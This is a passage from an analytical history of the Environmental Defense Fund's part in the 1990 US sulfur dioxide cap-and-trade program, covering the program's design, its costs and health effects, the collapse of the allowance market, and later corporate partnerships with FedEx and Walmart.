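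The cap mattered because, under a rate limit alone, emissions could have grown along with electricity generation from coal. That generation grew by 25% between 1990 and 2004, according to Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012) in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments*.

Like EDF, Kete and others at EPA wanted a cap, which was half of the environmentalists' "Holy Grail." But EDF could refuse to endorse the bill, and the White House could hardly replace EDF because no other major environmental group supported trading. Congress might have added a cap later, though McCauley and colleagues say that even the most sympathetic House committees had not previously proposed one together with a ten-million-ton cut. EDF's refusal was probably decisive, at least in getting a cap into the president's own bill.

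EDF can claim less credit for the size of the cut. Bush's advisers gave him options of six, eight and ten million tons. They believed costs would start to climb steeply after seven or eight million, and they recommended eight. Bush chose ten. William Reilly, the head of EPA, thought Bush wanted to soothe Canada, whose prime minister had joked about declaring war over acid rain. Others said a double-digit number sounded better. The deadline for the ten-million-ton cut was also later, 2000 instead of 1995 for eight million.

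EDF may have influenced the size of the cut indirectly by making it cheaper. Chan and colleagues doubt that the administration would have endorsed ten million tons without trading, and the ICF estimates make their doubt plausible. They also report that several former Bush officials said trading could not have passed Congress without the credibility that EDF gave it among environmentalists. Stavins, one of Chan's coauthors, and many of the people they consulted had helped create the program, so they had reason to think well of it, but the officials gained nothing by sharing the credit with EDF.

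### The attempt to censure EDF

Other environmental groups were angry. Some members of the Clean Air Coalition, the groups' alliance on air pollution, tried to censure EDF. Krupp said the coalition debated the motion at its national meeting. Smithsonian magazine quotes him as saying that EDF had sinned twice, by talking to a Republican White House and by promoting a "heretical idea." Both published accounts used here rely on Krupp for this story, and Fialka describes most of the other groups as neutral about trading. But Stavins also remembered that "EDF was all alone."

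The moral objection was that a permit to pollute implies a right to pollute. At a lunch at the Environmental Law Institute, the chair of the Sierra Club called this immoral. Senator Heinz replied that polluters "have always had the right to pollute" and "now we're going to charge them for it."

That line did not describe the law accurately, because the law gave nearly all the allowances away. A better answer is that conventional regulation also permits some pollution, since a plant that meets its emission limit pays nothing for what it still emits. Wirth told the groups that the real decision was "how much and where." The law also says that an allowance is not a property right, so that Congress could later reduce the number of allowances or abolish them without compensating anyone.

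Many environmentalists also had practical objections. They assumed that a market would be full of loopholes and that rich polluters would buy their way out of cleaning up. A plant can indeed buy permits and go on emitting as before, but this doesn't raise total emissions as long as the cap holds and somebody checks what plants emit.

Reilly complained that the coalition called the bill weak even though it contained the ten-million-ton cut the groups had asked for. He had a bill to defend, but he was right about the size of the cut. Environmentalists eventually accepted the acid rain provisions because they included both the cut and the cap. EDF had lost some of its allies' trust by using a method they opposed to get a result they wanted.

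### The bill in Congress

Bush announced his proposal on June 12, 1989, and thanked Project 88 in his speech. The following January he threatened to veto the Senate's version because it would cost too much. According to Garrett and Winner's *Legislative History of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (1992), Mitchell then took the bill off the floor and spent February negotiating with the administration in private. The Senate passed the compromise 89 to 11 in April 1990, and the House passed its own bill 401 to 21 in May. Bush signed the final bill on November 15.

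Byrd and other coal-state senators insisted on scrubbers because the bill let each utility choose its own method, and they expected many to switch to western coal. ICF predicted that northern Appalachia would have 7,000 to 20,000 fewer coal jobs by 2010. Byrd proposed to pay displaced miners half their salary and benefits for three years, at a cost of about half a billion dollars. The White House threatened a veto, and the Senate narrowly rejected the plan. The coal states still won extra allowances for plants that installed scrubbers.

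Once the lobbyists expected trading to pass, they concentrated on getting allowances. Legislators settled the shares in private and promised about 10% more than the cap allowed. Neither chamber voted on how to divide them. Goffman, who had moved from EDF to the staff of the Senate environment committee, had helped insert a clause that requires EPA, in this situation, to shrink the basic allotments proportionally until the total fits. Extra allowances for one state's plants therefore came out of everyone else's share and could not raise total emissions, whereas each concession under a rate limit would have increased pollution.

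### How the program works

EPA's *Title IV-Acid Deposition Control* (2015) reproduces the law, which defines an allowance as an authorization to emit one ton of sulfur dioxide "during or after a specified calendar year." The program took effect in two phases.

Phase I ran from 1995 to 1999 and covered the 263 dirtiest units (individual boilers or turbines) at 110 power plants, almost all of them east of the Mississippi. These were large units that emitted more than 2.5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu), a measure of the heat in the fuel. The basic formula gave each unit enough allowances to emit 2.5 pounds per million Btu while burning as much fuel as it had averaged from 1985 to 1987.

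Suppose a unit burned coal containing 20 trillion Btu a year in that period. At 2.5 pounds per million Btu, it would emit 50 million pounds, or 25,000 tons, so it receives 25,000 allowances a year. If it had actually been emitting 4 pounds per million Btu, it emitted 40,000 tons a year and must now cut 15,000 tons, buy 15,000 allowances, or do some of each. Its allotment is a fixed number of tons, so it gets no more allowances if it burns more coal than it used to.

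Phase II began in 2000 and extended the program to about 3,200 units, nearly all the fossil-fuel power plants in the continental United States. The permanent cap is 8.95 million tons a year, although bonus allowances raised the annual supply to about 9.4 million until 2009. Power plants had emitted about 17.5 million tons in 1980, so the cap cut their emissions by about 8.5 million tons, or roughly half. The rest of the promised ten-million-ton cut had to come from other sources.

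The government gave the allowances away because Congress and the administration thought it politically impossible to charge for them. Utilities already faced billions of dollars in cleanup costs, and paying for their remaining emissions might have doubled that amount. Free allowances also gave Congress something to offer the Midwest.

A free allowance still gives a plant a reason to cut emissions, because the plant cannot sell an allowance it uses. But the free allowances were a large gift, which Joskow and Schmalensee say people expected to be worth about $5 billion a year once the program was fully running. The government could have auctioned them and used the money to lower taxes. Chan and colleagues found that environmental groups put little pressure on Congress to consider this, so EDF did not drop an existing demand for an auction, though it also did not use its access to ask for one.

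EPA held back 2.8% of the allowances for a yearly auction and returned the proceeds to the utilities. New power companies had feared that established ones would refuse to sell them allowances at any price.

Banking lets the owner of an unused allowance save it for a later year. A Senate amendment allowed utilities to carry allowances from Phase I into Phase II. Banking rewards early cuts, but emissions can exceed the cap in a particular year if utilities use saved allowances, so the cap limits total emissions over many years rather than in each one.

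Emissions trading depended on reliable measurement. In EPA's earlier experiments, officials had to keep intervening in a complicated system of permits and credits. In the spring of 1989 Brian McLean, a career official at the agency, proposed dropping most of that. Every plant would have a device that measured its emissions continuously, and at the end of the year EPA would compare the total with the plant's allowances. Goffman called the proposal "heroic" because it took so much power away from McLean's own agency.

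After each year ends, a utility has 30 days to make sure it holds enough allowances, and EPA then cancels one for each ton emitted. A utility that falls short pays $2,000 for each ton not covered and must make additional cuts later. Industry had expected allowances to cost $500 to $1,000, so breaking the rules would cost more than obeying them. The law fixes the penalty in advance and EPA imposes it automatically, so the company has little to argue about in court.

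### A worked example

Suppose two plants each emit 30,000 tons a year and receive 20,000 allowances. Each must either cut 10,000 tons or buy allowances to cover them. Plant A can cut its emissions for $100 a ton by switching to cleaner coal. Plant B would have to install equipment, at $500 a ton.

If the government orders each plant to cut 10,000 tons, Plant A spends $1 million and Plant B spends $5 million, for a total of $6 million. If Plant A makes all 20,000 tons of cuts instead, the total is only $2 million. Emissions are 40,000 tons either way. Trading gives Plant A a reason to make the extra cuts. It then emits 10,000 tons and has 10,000 spare allowances, which it can sell to Plant B, which needs that many.

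In May 1992 the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency Selznick had studied, made the first purchase under the program, at $250 a ton. At that price Plant B pays Plant A $2.5 million, and the two plants end up as follows.

| | Plant A | Plant B | Both plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of uniform cuts | $1 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| Spending on cuts with trading | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |
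| Payment for 10,000 allowances | receives $2.5 million | pays $2.5 million | $0 |
| Net result with trading | gains $0.5 million | pays $2.5 million | pay $2 million |
| Saving compared with uniform cuts | $1.5 million | $2.5 million | $4 million |

Both plants are better off, and Plant A makes a profit. Both would gain at any price between $100 and $500. A higher price would give Plant A more of the $4 million saving, and at $300 the plants would split it equally. The total saving is the same at any price because it comes entirely from the difference in the two plants' costs. If both could cut emissions for $300 a ton, they would have no reason to trade.

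At real plants, the first cuts are usually the cheapest and each further ton costs more. Plant A would therefore stop cutting when the next ton cost more than an allowance, and Plant B would make any cuts of its own that cost less than an allowance. A rule requiring scrubbers at both plants would have been worse than the uniform cut in the example, because Plant A could not have used the cheaper coal.

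The example also assumes that the plants are willing to trade, but at first real utilities were not. John Henry, Gray's hiking companion, had become an allowance broker and spent 18 months trying to get utility executives to make the first purchase. They did not trust a piece of paper that the government had printed. Finally he phoned Gray and asked whether the White House could order the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency, to start buying. The agency then became the first buyer in a market meant to replace government direction.

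Plant B has not cut its emissions, so the people downwind of it are no better off unless Plant A's smoke was reaching them too. Northeastern states raised this objection because they feared that Midwestern plants would buy allowances and keep polluting. Supporters of the bill answered that computer models predicted the biggest cuts at the large Midwestern plants that did the most damage, and that the older limits on sulfur dioxide in local air would stay in force.

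## What the acid rain program achieved, 1995 to 2026

Emissions certainly fell under the acid rain program. Trading emissions allowances also saved money, though probably less than its admirers say. There is little evidence that trading made the cuts better for health and the environment, and some that it made them slightly worse.

### Emissions and the railroads

American power plants emitted 15.9 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2004, a fall of 36%, according to Schmalensee and Stavins. Their emissions fell below the permanent cap of 8.95 million tons in 2007 and were 5.1 million in 2010. Almost every plant complied every year.

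Many of the cuts came early. *From Obstacle to Opportunity* (Aulisi, Dudek and colleagues, 2000), written by EDF staff, calculated that plants in Phase I emitted 22% less than their basic allotments, or 7.3 million tons less over five years. Dudek and his co-author Goffman had helped write the law, but the numbers came from EPA's compliance records. The paper called these reductions "extra", which slightly overstates them because utilities could save their unused allowances and emit those tons later. Counting bonus and auctioned allowances, utilities finished Phase I with 11.6 million unused allowances. In 2002 they emitted 10.2 million tons, about a million more than that year's new allowances covered. They needed their saved allowances until 2006, when emissions dropped below the annual allocation, according to a chart from the federal energy regulator, FERC's *SO2 Allowances Available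 for Compliance and SO2 Emission Output under Cap-and-Trade* (2008).

Some of the decline would have happened without the program, because low-sulfur coal became cheaper to ship by rail. Until 1976 a federal commission set freight rates. Laws passed in 1976 and 1980 let railroads set their own prices and sign private contracts with customers, and the average cost of hauling coal from the Powder River Basin, in Wyoming and Montana, to Midwestern power plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. The basin's coal is the cheapest to mine and the lowest in sulfur of the country's three major deposits. Utilities also found inexpensive ways to adapt boilers designed for eastern coal, so some plants switched to basin coal simply to save money on fuel. Emissions from the units the program would later cover were already falling between 1985 and 1993.

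Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about one third of the emissions cuts in the program's early years to railroad deregulation and two thirds to the program. EPA's *What is the cause of the large decrease in electric utility emissions* attributes the decrease "primarily" to the program, which is consistent with that split.

The cheap coal also affected how utilities complied. Of the 263 units that had to take part in Phase I, 52% mainly switched to low-sulfur coal or blended it with what they already burned, and they made 59% of the emission cuts. About 10% installed scrubbers, and they made another 28%. Senator Byrd had correctly expected many utilities to buy western coal if the law let them choose.

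The program deserves much less credit for what happened after 2010. EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* put 2021 sulfur dioxide emissions at 936,000 tons, 94% below 1990. The 1990 law did not require emissions to fall below 8.95 million tons, so most of the later decline must have other causes. These include the long decline of coal and stricter power plant rules, some of which utilities were already preparing for by 2005.

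### How much trading saved

Schmalensee and Stavins report that trading cut the cost of compliance by at least 15% and perhaps as much as 90%. The range is wide because researchers compared what utilities spent with what they would have spent under another policy, and they chose different policies for the comparison. The estimated saving is very large if the alternative is a scrubber on every plant. It is smaller if the alternative is a uniform emission rate that each plant can meet however it likes, because plants could have bought western coal under that rule too. The estimates also cover different years, and several are forecasts that assumed utilities would find the cheapest combination of cuts.

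The best-known skeptic was Curtis Moore, Republican counsel to the Senate environment committee until 1989. In *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*, published in Environmental Law Reporter in 2004, he said he could find no evidence that trading had reduced costs. He argued that if anything had saved money, it was the cap, because "it costs less to do less." He was right that low costs alone prove little about trading. EPA reported that early allowance prices were well below projections partly because low-sulfur coal was so cheap. Isolating the effect of trading requires comparing the cost of the same total cut with and without it.

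Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) made that comparison for 2002 in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*. (H. Ron Chan, an economist at Manchester, is not the Chan who wrote with Stavins.) They chose 2002 because Phase II was fully running by then and EPA had not yet proposed the tighter rules that changed utilities' plans. They studied 761 coal-burning units, nearly all of those not already subject to older federal standards for new plants.

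The researchers' model gave each unit 72 options: 36 ways of buying coal from one or two of eight regions, each with or without a scrubber. They used the plants' actual choices to infer how much weight owners gave to each cost, including costs with no listed price, such as adapting an old boiler. Then they removed the allowance price from the model and imposed a single maximum emission rate on every unit, adjusting it until total emissions matched those under trading, about 7.1 million tons. Under this uniform standard, 204 units would have had to cut emissions further than they did under trading, mostly by buying cleaner and more expensive coal.

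Trading saved about $200 million for the year, in 1995 dollars, or roughly 20%. Two earlier forecasts for Phase II were $784 million and $1.92 billion a year.

Chan and colleagues regard $200 million as a lower bound. The 761 units emitted 40% more than their allowances for the year permitted and covered the excess with saved and purchased allowances. The uniform standard that matched those emissions was therefore fairly lax, which left less for trading to save. Their model also leaves out the value of banking allowances. But they could overstate the savings by assuming that every plant would have generated as much electricity under the uniform standard. Some of the dirtiest plants might have run less or closed, which would have made the standard cheaper than they estimated.

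Utilities also passed up some of the savings. Between 1996 and 2002, 14 of the units installed scrubbers that removed sulfur dioxide at $247 to $1,702 a ton, when an allowance cost about $160. This added $88 million to utilities' costs in 2002. According to an earlier study that Chan and colleagues cite, utilities spent slightly more in 1995 and 1996 than they would have under a uniform standard. Executives were new to the market, state regulators influenced their choices, and the law rewarded scrubbers with extra allowances.

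So Moore was probably right about the first two years and wrong about 2002. A saving of a fifth is far less than 90%, but it is measured against a flexible uniform standard, which is a demanding comparison. In the 1980s most environmental groups asked for scrubbers on old plants, and EDF's idea would have saved much more compared with that policy. Nobody can know the actual saving, because it depends on what Congress would have passed instead.

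### Where the pollution went

One allowance covers one ton of sulfur dioxide emitted anywhere in the country, but a ton does more harm in some places than in others. Sulfur dioxide turns into fine particles in the air, which damage the lungs and hearts of people downwind. Chan and colleagues used a second model to trace each plant's emissions to particle levels, and then to illness and deaths, in each county. They valued each death at $6 million in 2000 dollars. Their two comparisons seem at first to contradict each other.

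| | Trading compared with a uniform standard | Trading compared with no trading |
|---|---|---|
| Plants included | 761 older coal units | All units in the program |
| Total emissions in both cases | About 7.1 million tons | 10.2 million tons |
| Cost of compliance | $200 million lower with trading | Not estimated |
| Health damage | $170 million lower with trading | $2.1 billion higher with trading |
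| Deaths in 2002 | 25 fewer with trading | 386 more with trading |

The no-trading case limits each unit's emissions to its own allowances for 2002, plus any of its own saved allowances that it used that year. The 761 older units received allowances for about 5 million tons but emitted about 7 million. They covered two thirds of the difference with allowances from other plants, mainly units that burned oil or gas and newer coal plants that earlier rules had already forced to be clean. Trading moved pollution toward more populated areas, because the sellers were more often in thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi and the buyers were in the Midwest and East.

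The comparison with a uniform standard cannot detect this movement, because it gives the older units the same 7 million tons in both cases, including the tons they bought from other plants. It measures only how tons were redistributed among the older plants, most of which were near large populations anyway. The difference of $170 million is 0.18% of the damage those plants did.

Chan and colleagues warn against subtracting the $200 million saving from the $2.1 billion of extra damage to conclude that trading did more harm than good. The two figures cover different sets of plants, and they did not estimate what trading saved across the whole program. The damage figure also depends on the value placed on a life, and drops to $750 million at $2 million per death. On the other hand, the no-trading case assumes that plants in southern California would have used their full allotments, which state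 rules would probably have prevented. Correcting that assumption would make trading look worse.

Earlier studies had found that trading created no significant "hot spots," places where pollution rises to dangerous levels. Both findings can be true because the increases Chan and colleagues found were small and spread over many people. In most of the counties where trading increased the damage, it did so by between 1% and 5%. The added damage exceeded $50 million in fewer than ten counties, in and around Pittsburgh, Washington and Baltimore. These increases are relative to a hypothetical 2002 without trading, so they do not mean that the air was dirtier than in 1990.

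Moore gave a much larger toll. He cited a report by the consulting firm Abt Associates, which found that 252 of 600 power plants emitted more sulfur dioxide in 2001 than in 1990, and wrote that these increases caused between 4,800 and 5,600 premature deaths in 2001. But Abt's estimate covered deaths from all the emissions of 41 large plants, including some that had made small cuts. It did not measure the deaths caused by the increases, let alone by trading. The 386 deaths in Chan and colleagues' study are a much better estimate of trading's effect. Moore was right that some places lost out, though. Emissions from three plants in western Pennsylvania rose from 408,000 tons a year to 483,000.

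The Northeastern states had worried about this in 1990. One remedy would have been an exchange rate requiring a plant near a big city to hold more allowances per ton than one in the desert. Economists proposed such a system for sulfur dioxide in 2009. It would have been harder to run than a market in which every ton counts the same, and probably harder to get through the 1990 Congress, which was already fighting over each state's share.

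### Lakes and lungs

Congress passed the law mainly to save lakes, streams and forests, and these recovered slowly. Moore reported that 41% of lakes in the Adirondacks and nearly 15% of those in New England were still acidic. Decades of acid had washed out the minerals that let soil neutralize it, and even a large cut in emissions does not restore them quickly. Schmalensee and Stavins, who admire the program, agree that the ecological benefits were fairly small. They estimate these benefits at about $0.5 billion a year, compared with costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion, although they mention one study that found ecological benefits greater than the costs.

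Schmalensee and Stavins estimate the program's total benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, nearly all from better health and above all from fewer early deaths. Some studies done when the law passed had expected the benefits to roughly equal the costs. In the decade that followed, researchers found much stronger evidence that fine particles kill people.

Moore quotes Senator Mitchell telling the Senate in 1990 that sulfates might be causing as many as 50,000 premature deaths a year, so Schmalensee and Stavins go too far when they describe the health benefits as completely unanticipated. But nobody used health to decide how large the emissions cut should be.

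The savings from trading are small next to these figures. Even at the low end, $59 billion for a cut of ten million tons is about $6,000 a ton. At that value, the two million tons that Bush added to his advisers' recommendation were worth roughly $12 billion a year, or 60 times the $200 million that trading saved the older plants in 2002. If the promise of cheaper cuts helped persuade Bush to choose the larger number, as seems plausible, that influence was worth far more than the savings. The cap, which EDF had insisted on, was also worth far more than the savings.

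### Innovation

Moore thought trading had discouraged better technology, which its supporters had said it would encourage. His main example was a kind of power plant that turns coal into gas and removes the pollutants before burning the gas. He said such plants could cut sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, mercury and carbon dioxide by up to 99%. American utilities had built only two since 1990, both with federal subsidies and neither because of the acid rain program. Congress had also reserved 300,000 bonus allowances for utilities that invested in renewable energy or conservation, but by November 2002 EPA had handed out only 47,493.

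Moore conceded that there had been other kinds of innovation, such as new railroad track and better ways of unloading western coal. Schmalensee and Stavins cite research showing that the program also improved pollution-control equipment and how plants operated it. One would expect this from a market that priced only one pollutant. Utilities looked for cheaper ways to remove sulfur and had no reason to pay for removing mercury as well.

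But that objection applies mostly to regulating one pollutant at a time. A uniform limit on sulfur dioxide would not have rewarded a utility for cutting mercury either. Moore preferred rules strict enough to force companies to develop new technology. Such rules might have produced more coal gasification plants, but at a much higher cost, which he does not estimate.

### How the market ended

By 2002 an allowance cost between $150 and $200, while each ton of sulfur dioxide caused thousands of dollars in harm. Lowering the cap was the obvious response, but Congress had set it in the law and given EPA no power to change it.

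President George W. Bush asked Congress for a much lower cap in 2002, but his bill died in committee in March 2005. EPA then tried to get the same result under its existing powers. According to Schmalensee and Stavins, its Clean Air Interstate Rule, issued in May 2005, would have made plants in many eastern states surrender three allowances instead of one for each ton they emitted. Utilities could use saved allowances under the new rule, so they wanted more of them. The price at EPA's annual auction rose from $273 in 2004 to $703 in 2005, and the open-market price passed $1,200 later that year. Prices rose further because Hurricanes Katrina and Rita disrupted natural gas supplies and tracks failed on the rail lines from the Powder River Basin.

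Then the price fell just as quickly. EPA announced that it would reexamine the rule, and in June 2006 North Carolina, other states and several utilities sued. The states cited a provision of the Clean Air Act that requires each state to keep its pollution from spoiling its neighbors' air. Under a national market, a plant upwind of North Carolina could buy allowances instead of cutting its emissions. On July 11, 2008, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule, and allowances fell from $315 to $115 in one day.

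The court's objection was close to the problem that Chan and colleagues later measured. The market treated all tons of emissions alike, even though where they landed mattered under the law.

In December 2008 the court let the rule stay in force until EPA could replace it. EPA completed the replacement in 2011, giving each state its own limit and allowing only restricted trading between states. Plants now had to meet the state limits regardless of how many national allowances they held, so the allowances were almost useless to them. At the 2012 auction the price was 56 cents, or 12 cents for allowances that buyers could not use for another seven years.

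The program is still law, and EPA still holds the auction. On March 31, 2026, it offered 125,000 allowances for immediate use and another 125,000 for use from 2033. EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026) records no bids for either.

EDF and its allies had built a market with an emissions cap that only Congress could change. When new evidence showed that the cap was too high, the attempt to lower it without Congress wrecked the market, though emissions kept falling under the rules that followed.

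### The increase in 2025

Coal plants emitted about 705,000 tons of sulfur dioxide in 2025, up from 597,000 in 2024, according to *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly 2026, E&E News). That is an 18% increase, though EconoFact reported 15%, using the same EPA database. Even after the increase, emissions were less than 5% of what power plants emitted in 1990.

Part of the reported increase may be an error. The Limestone plant in East Texas reported about 17,000 tons of sulfur dioxide, up from 4,500 in 2024. Its owner, NRG Energy, told Reilly that a monitor had broken down and that EPA's rules for filling in missing data had produced too high a number. If NRG is right and Limestone's true emissions did not change, the national increase was about 16%.

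Most of it came from burning more coal. The federal energy statistics agency, EIA, reports in *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions* (2026) that coal plants generated 13% more electricity in 2025 and gas plants 4% less. EIA had expected a temporary rebound in coal because demand for electricity was growing and gas had become more expensive. Experts Reilly interviewed also pointed to demand, including from new data centers.

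Higher generation does not explain the whole increase, because emissions grew faster than generation. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, calculated in *Coal Pollution Spikes After Trump's Free Pass to Pollute* that coal plants emitted about 7% more sulfur dioxide per unit of electricity. NRDC used a lower figure for the growth in coal power, 11%. With EIA's figure of 13%, the rise per unit was only about 4% or 5%. With either figure, higher generation accounts for between three fifths and three quarters of the total increase in emissions.

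NRDC blames the Trump administration for the dirtier electricity. In 2025 the president exempted 71 coal plants from tighter limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants, after EPA invited owners to apply by email. Sulfur dioxide emissions from those plants rose 24%, nearly twice the rate at other plants. EPA's spokesperson told Reilly that the toxics limits had "little or nothing to do" with sulfur dioxide and accused NRDC of trying to drum up donations.

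EPA has a point about the rule itself. The tighter limits did not cover sulfur dioxide and were not due to take effect until 2027, so the exemptions did not relax any sulfur dioxide limit in 2025. In NRDC's *The Pollution That Causes Acid Rain Is Back on the Rise*, policy analyst Amanda Levin suggests a less direct effect, in which owners who expect lax enforcement put less effort into controlling pollution in general. Scrubbers use electricity that a plant could otherwise sell, so owners save a little money by running them less. This is plausible, but the owners who asked for exemptions may have differed from the rest to begin with. NRDC itself says that plants ran for more hours and that some may have bought dirtier coal. It is also suing the administration over the exemptions.

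The acid rain cap did nothing to prevent this. It still allows 8.95 million tons a year, more than twelve times what coal plants emitted in 2025. In 2002, a utility that emitted 10,000 more tons by running its scrubbers less would have used up allowances worth $1.5 million to $2 million. Nobody will buy those allowances now, so a plant's owner pays nothing for an additional ton, as long as the plant stays within the limits set by other rules.

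The increase may not last. The EIA forecast that coal's share of American electricity would fall from 17% in 2025 to 15% in 2026, and Canary Media's *Power sector emissions set to fall in US amid lower coal use* reported that the power industry's carbon dioxide emissions were on course to decline in 2026. Levin does not expect acid rain to return, because utilities have not opened a new coal plant in more than a decade. Congress could still lower the cap, but it has not changed it since 1990.

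## Partnerships after McDonald's, 1991 to 2024

In 1994 EDF set up a permanent team, the Alliance for Environmental Innovation, to repeat what it had done with McDonald's. It ran the Alliance jointly with the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large philanthropy. Each project needed the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, so the Alliance could work with only a few companies at once. It hoped that their competitors would copy them.

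### The Alliance's rules

Elizabeth Fastiggi's guide for other advocacy groups, *Catalyzing Environmental Results* (1999), explained how the Alliance worked. After months of talks, senior managers on both sides signed an agreement. As with McDonald's, EDF took no money, limited the use of its name, and stayed free to campaign or withdraw. The Alliance could also add a dissent to the final report, and in return it did not disclose the company's confidential data.

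The company still decided whether to act on the advice, so the Alliance relied on publicity. It usually announced each project to the press and always finished with a joint public report, which Fastiggi thought would create "a public expectation that substantive action will result."

The Alliance also tried to show that each proposal would cut the company's costs, reduce its risks or increase its revenue. Fastiggi wrote that environmental measures rarely last inside a company unless they pay. For example, the Alliance worked with UPS on a reusable overnight envelope and a plan to use less packaging material. The Alliance estimated in *Environment-Business Partnerships Set a Green Trend* that the plan would save UPS $1.6 million a year. Measures that would help the environment but only cost the company money had little chance under this method.

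Fastiggi wrote that when a market leader acts, its competitors often follow. The Environmental Defense Fund still held this view in 2009, when it told supporters that every partnership aimed to improve "an entire economic sector." By that standard, a partnership that changes only the partner company has largely failed.

### The FedEx hybrid truck

EDF approached FedEx in early 2000 about building a cleaner delivery truck. Delivery trucks stop and start all day, which suits a hybrid because its electric motor recovers energy during braking. *FedEx and Environmental Defense*, a Stanford teaching case (Hoyt, 2006), reports that EDF again took no money and that any solution had to be available to other companies. The partners set performance goals without specifying a technology and invited manufacturers to compete. More than 20 replied, two delivered prototypes, and a team led by Eaton, a maker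 of truck transmissions, won.

The table compares the partners' goals with an independent laboratory's 2002 test of the prototype, the Environmental Defense Fund's 2003 press release *FedEx Express Introduces Hybrid Electric Truck*, and the results EDF reported by 2005. All figures are relative to FedEx's standard truck.

| | Goal | 2002 test | 2003 press release | Reported by 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
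| Miles per gallon | up 50% | up 45% | up 50% | up 57% |
| Soot particles | down 90% | down 93% | down 90% | down 96% |
| Nitrogen oxides | down 90% | down 54% | down 75% | down 65% |

The truck was a technical success. FedEx (2008) reported a 42% improvement in fuel economy after two million miles of deliveries. In both sets of results, however, the cut in nitrogen oxides was smaller than promised in the press release.

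FedEx bought very few of the hybrid trucks. The 2003 press release said that the program had "the potential to replace the company's 30,000 medium duty trucks" within ten years. BusinessWeek later treated this as a plan to add 3,000 a year. *Little Green Lies* (2007), a post on the blog Managerial Econ, quotes BusinessWeek's report that FedEx had bought fewer than 100 and that EPA had given the program a prize in 2004. FedEx had not promised 3,000 a year, but the press release encouraged people to expect thousands. The company had 172 hybrids of several types by October 2008. About a year later, after converting 92 old trucks, it had 264, less than 1% of 30,000.

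The main problem was cost. The partners had wanted a truck that cost no more than a diesel one over its lifetime, but Automotive Fleet's *FedEx's Hybrid Program Hits Snags* (2008) reported that the hybrid system carried a 75% price premium. Mitch Jackson, FedEx's environmental director, said the trucks did not pay for themselves even over 12 years. Prices would fall if Eaton could build more, but it needed orders for 500 to 1,000 a year to justify the tooling, and FedEx was ordering a few dozen at a time. One manufacturer had dropped out of the competition because FedEx would not commit to buying any trucks.

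FedEx might have broken this deadlock by itself. Hoyt cites a study that put the price of an ordinary diesel truck at $40,000, so a 75% premium would be about $30,000 per truck. At that premium, 1,000 hybrids would have cost roughly $30 million extra in the first year. FedEx Express had revenue of $19.5 billion in 2005. But the partnership did not require FedEx to spend the money, and the business case was against doing so.

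Other companies followed FedEx, but on a similarly small scale. Work Truck's *FedEx Implements Green Fleet Initiative* (2008) counted more than 30 companies with hybrid trucks and said FedEx had helped its competitors adopt them. UPS, FedEx's main rival, ordered 50 trucks with Eaton's hybrid system in 2006 and put another 200 hybrids on the road in 2010. Eaton had about 2,400 systems in use worldwide that year, while the United States alone had about 400,000 trucks in the FedEx truck's weight class.

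Eaton stopped selling hybrid systems in North America in 2014 because "there really isn't a market for those products," its spokesman said in *Eaton Discontinues Diesel-Electric Hybrid Trucks* (Lockridge and Park, 2014). Orders had dropped after federal tax credits expired. The National Academies' *Review of the 21st Century Truck Partnership* (2015) also blamed cheaper fuel and truck buyers who often wanted their money back within two years.

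It is also unclear how much EDF sped up the technology. In 1999 Eaton identified delivery vans as a market for hybrids, and in early 2000 it started its own program, before it was involved with EDF. When Eaton told FedEx about this work that fall, FedEx advised it not to waste its money. But the competition gave Eaton a demanding customer and a deadline, so EDF probably helped the first trucks arrive somewhat sooner.

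FedEx reported that its hybrids had saved 150,000 gallons of fuel since 2004, while smaller vans and better routes had saved 45 million gallons since 2005, or 300 times as much.

The project may have done more good in Washington. FedEx asked Congress for fuel economy standards for medium and heavy trucks, and according to Work Truck it was the only commercial fleet to do so. The first such standards took effect with 2014 models and applied to every manufacturer, though they didn't require hybrids. It is hard to say how much FedEx's support mattered, or how much EDF had to do with it.

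### Walmart and the billion tons

Walmart could put pressure on far more companies than FedEx could, because thousands of suppliers depend on it. Adam Rome, an environmental historian at the University at Buffalo, recounts in *Plan C for Greening Business* (Stanford Social Innovation Review) how the partnership began in 2005. At the time, unions, feminists, small-town shopkeepers and opponents of sprawl were all campaigning against Walmart. EDF helped persuade Walmart's chief executive to commit the company to renewable energy and zero waste, though without target dates. EDF also suggested promoting efficient light bulbs, and Walmart pledged to sell 100 million of them.

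In 2007 EDF opened an office in Bentonville, Arkansas, where Walmart has its headquarters, so its staff could work with the company every day. EDF took no money from Walmart but accepted donations from the Walton family, whose fortune comes from the company.

Planet Tracker (2023), a research group that analyzes companies for investors, attributed 93.5% of Walmart's 2021 greenhouse gas emissions to its supply chain and to customers' use of its products. In 2017 Walmart launched Project Gigaton, with EDF as a key partner, which aimed to "reduce, avoid or sequester" a billion metric tons of these emissions by 2030. EDF's Walmart specialist called the project "corporate America's 'moonshot,'" and Fortune (2024) compared the target to roughly a year of Japan's emissions.

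Walmart (2024) announced in February 2024 that it had reached the goal six years early, with more than 5,900 suppliers taking part. Rome puts this at only about 5% of Walmart's suppliers, but most were large, and together they accounted for most of its sales.

The billion tons represents emissions that suppliers reported avoiding, rather than a fall in anyone's measured emissions. A supplier reports a change, such as a more efficient factory or lighter packaging, and can use Walmart's calculators to convert it into the tons it would otherwise have emitted. Walmart said in a release on CSRwire that it based the calculators on guidance from EDF, the World Wildlife Fund and CDP, a nonprofit that collects companies' climate data.

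Suppose a factory emits 10,000 tons a year making a million boxes of cereal. New ovens cut the emissions per box by a fifth, and the factory then increases production to 1.5 million boxes. It now emits 12,000 tons a year, but with the old ovens it would have emitted 15,000. The company has avoided 3,000 tons a year even though its emissions have risen by 2,000.

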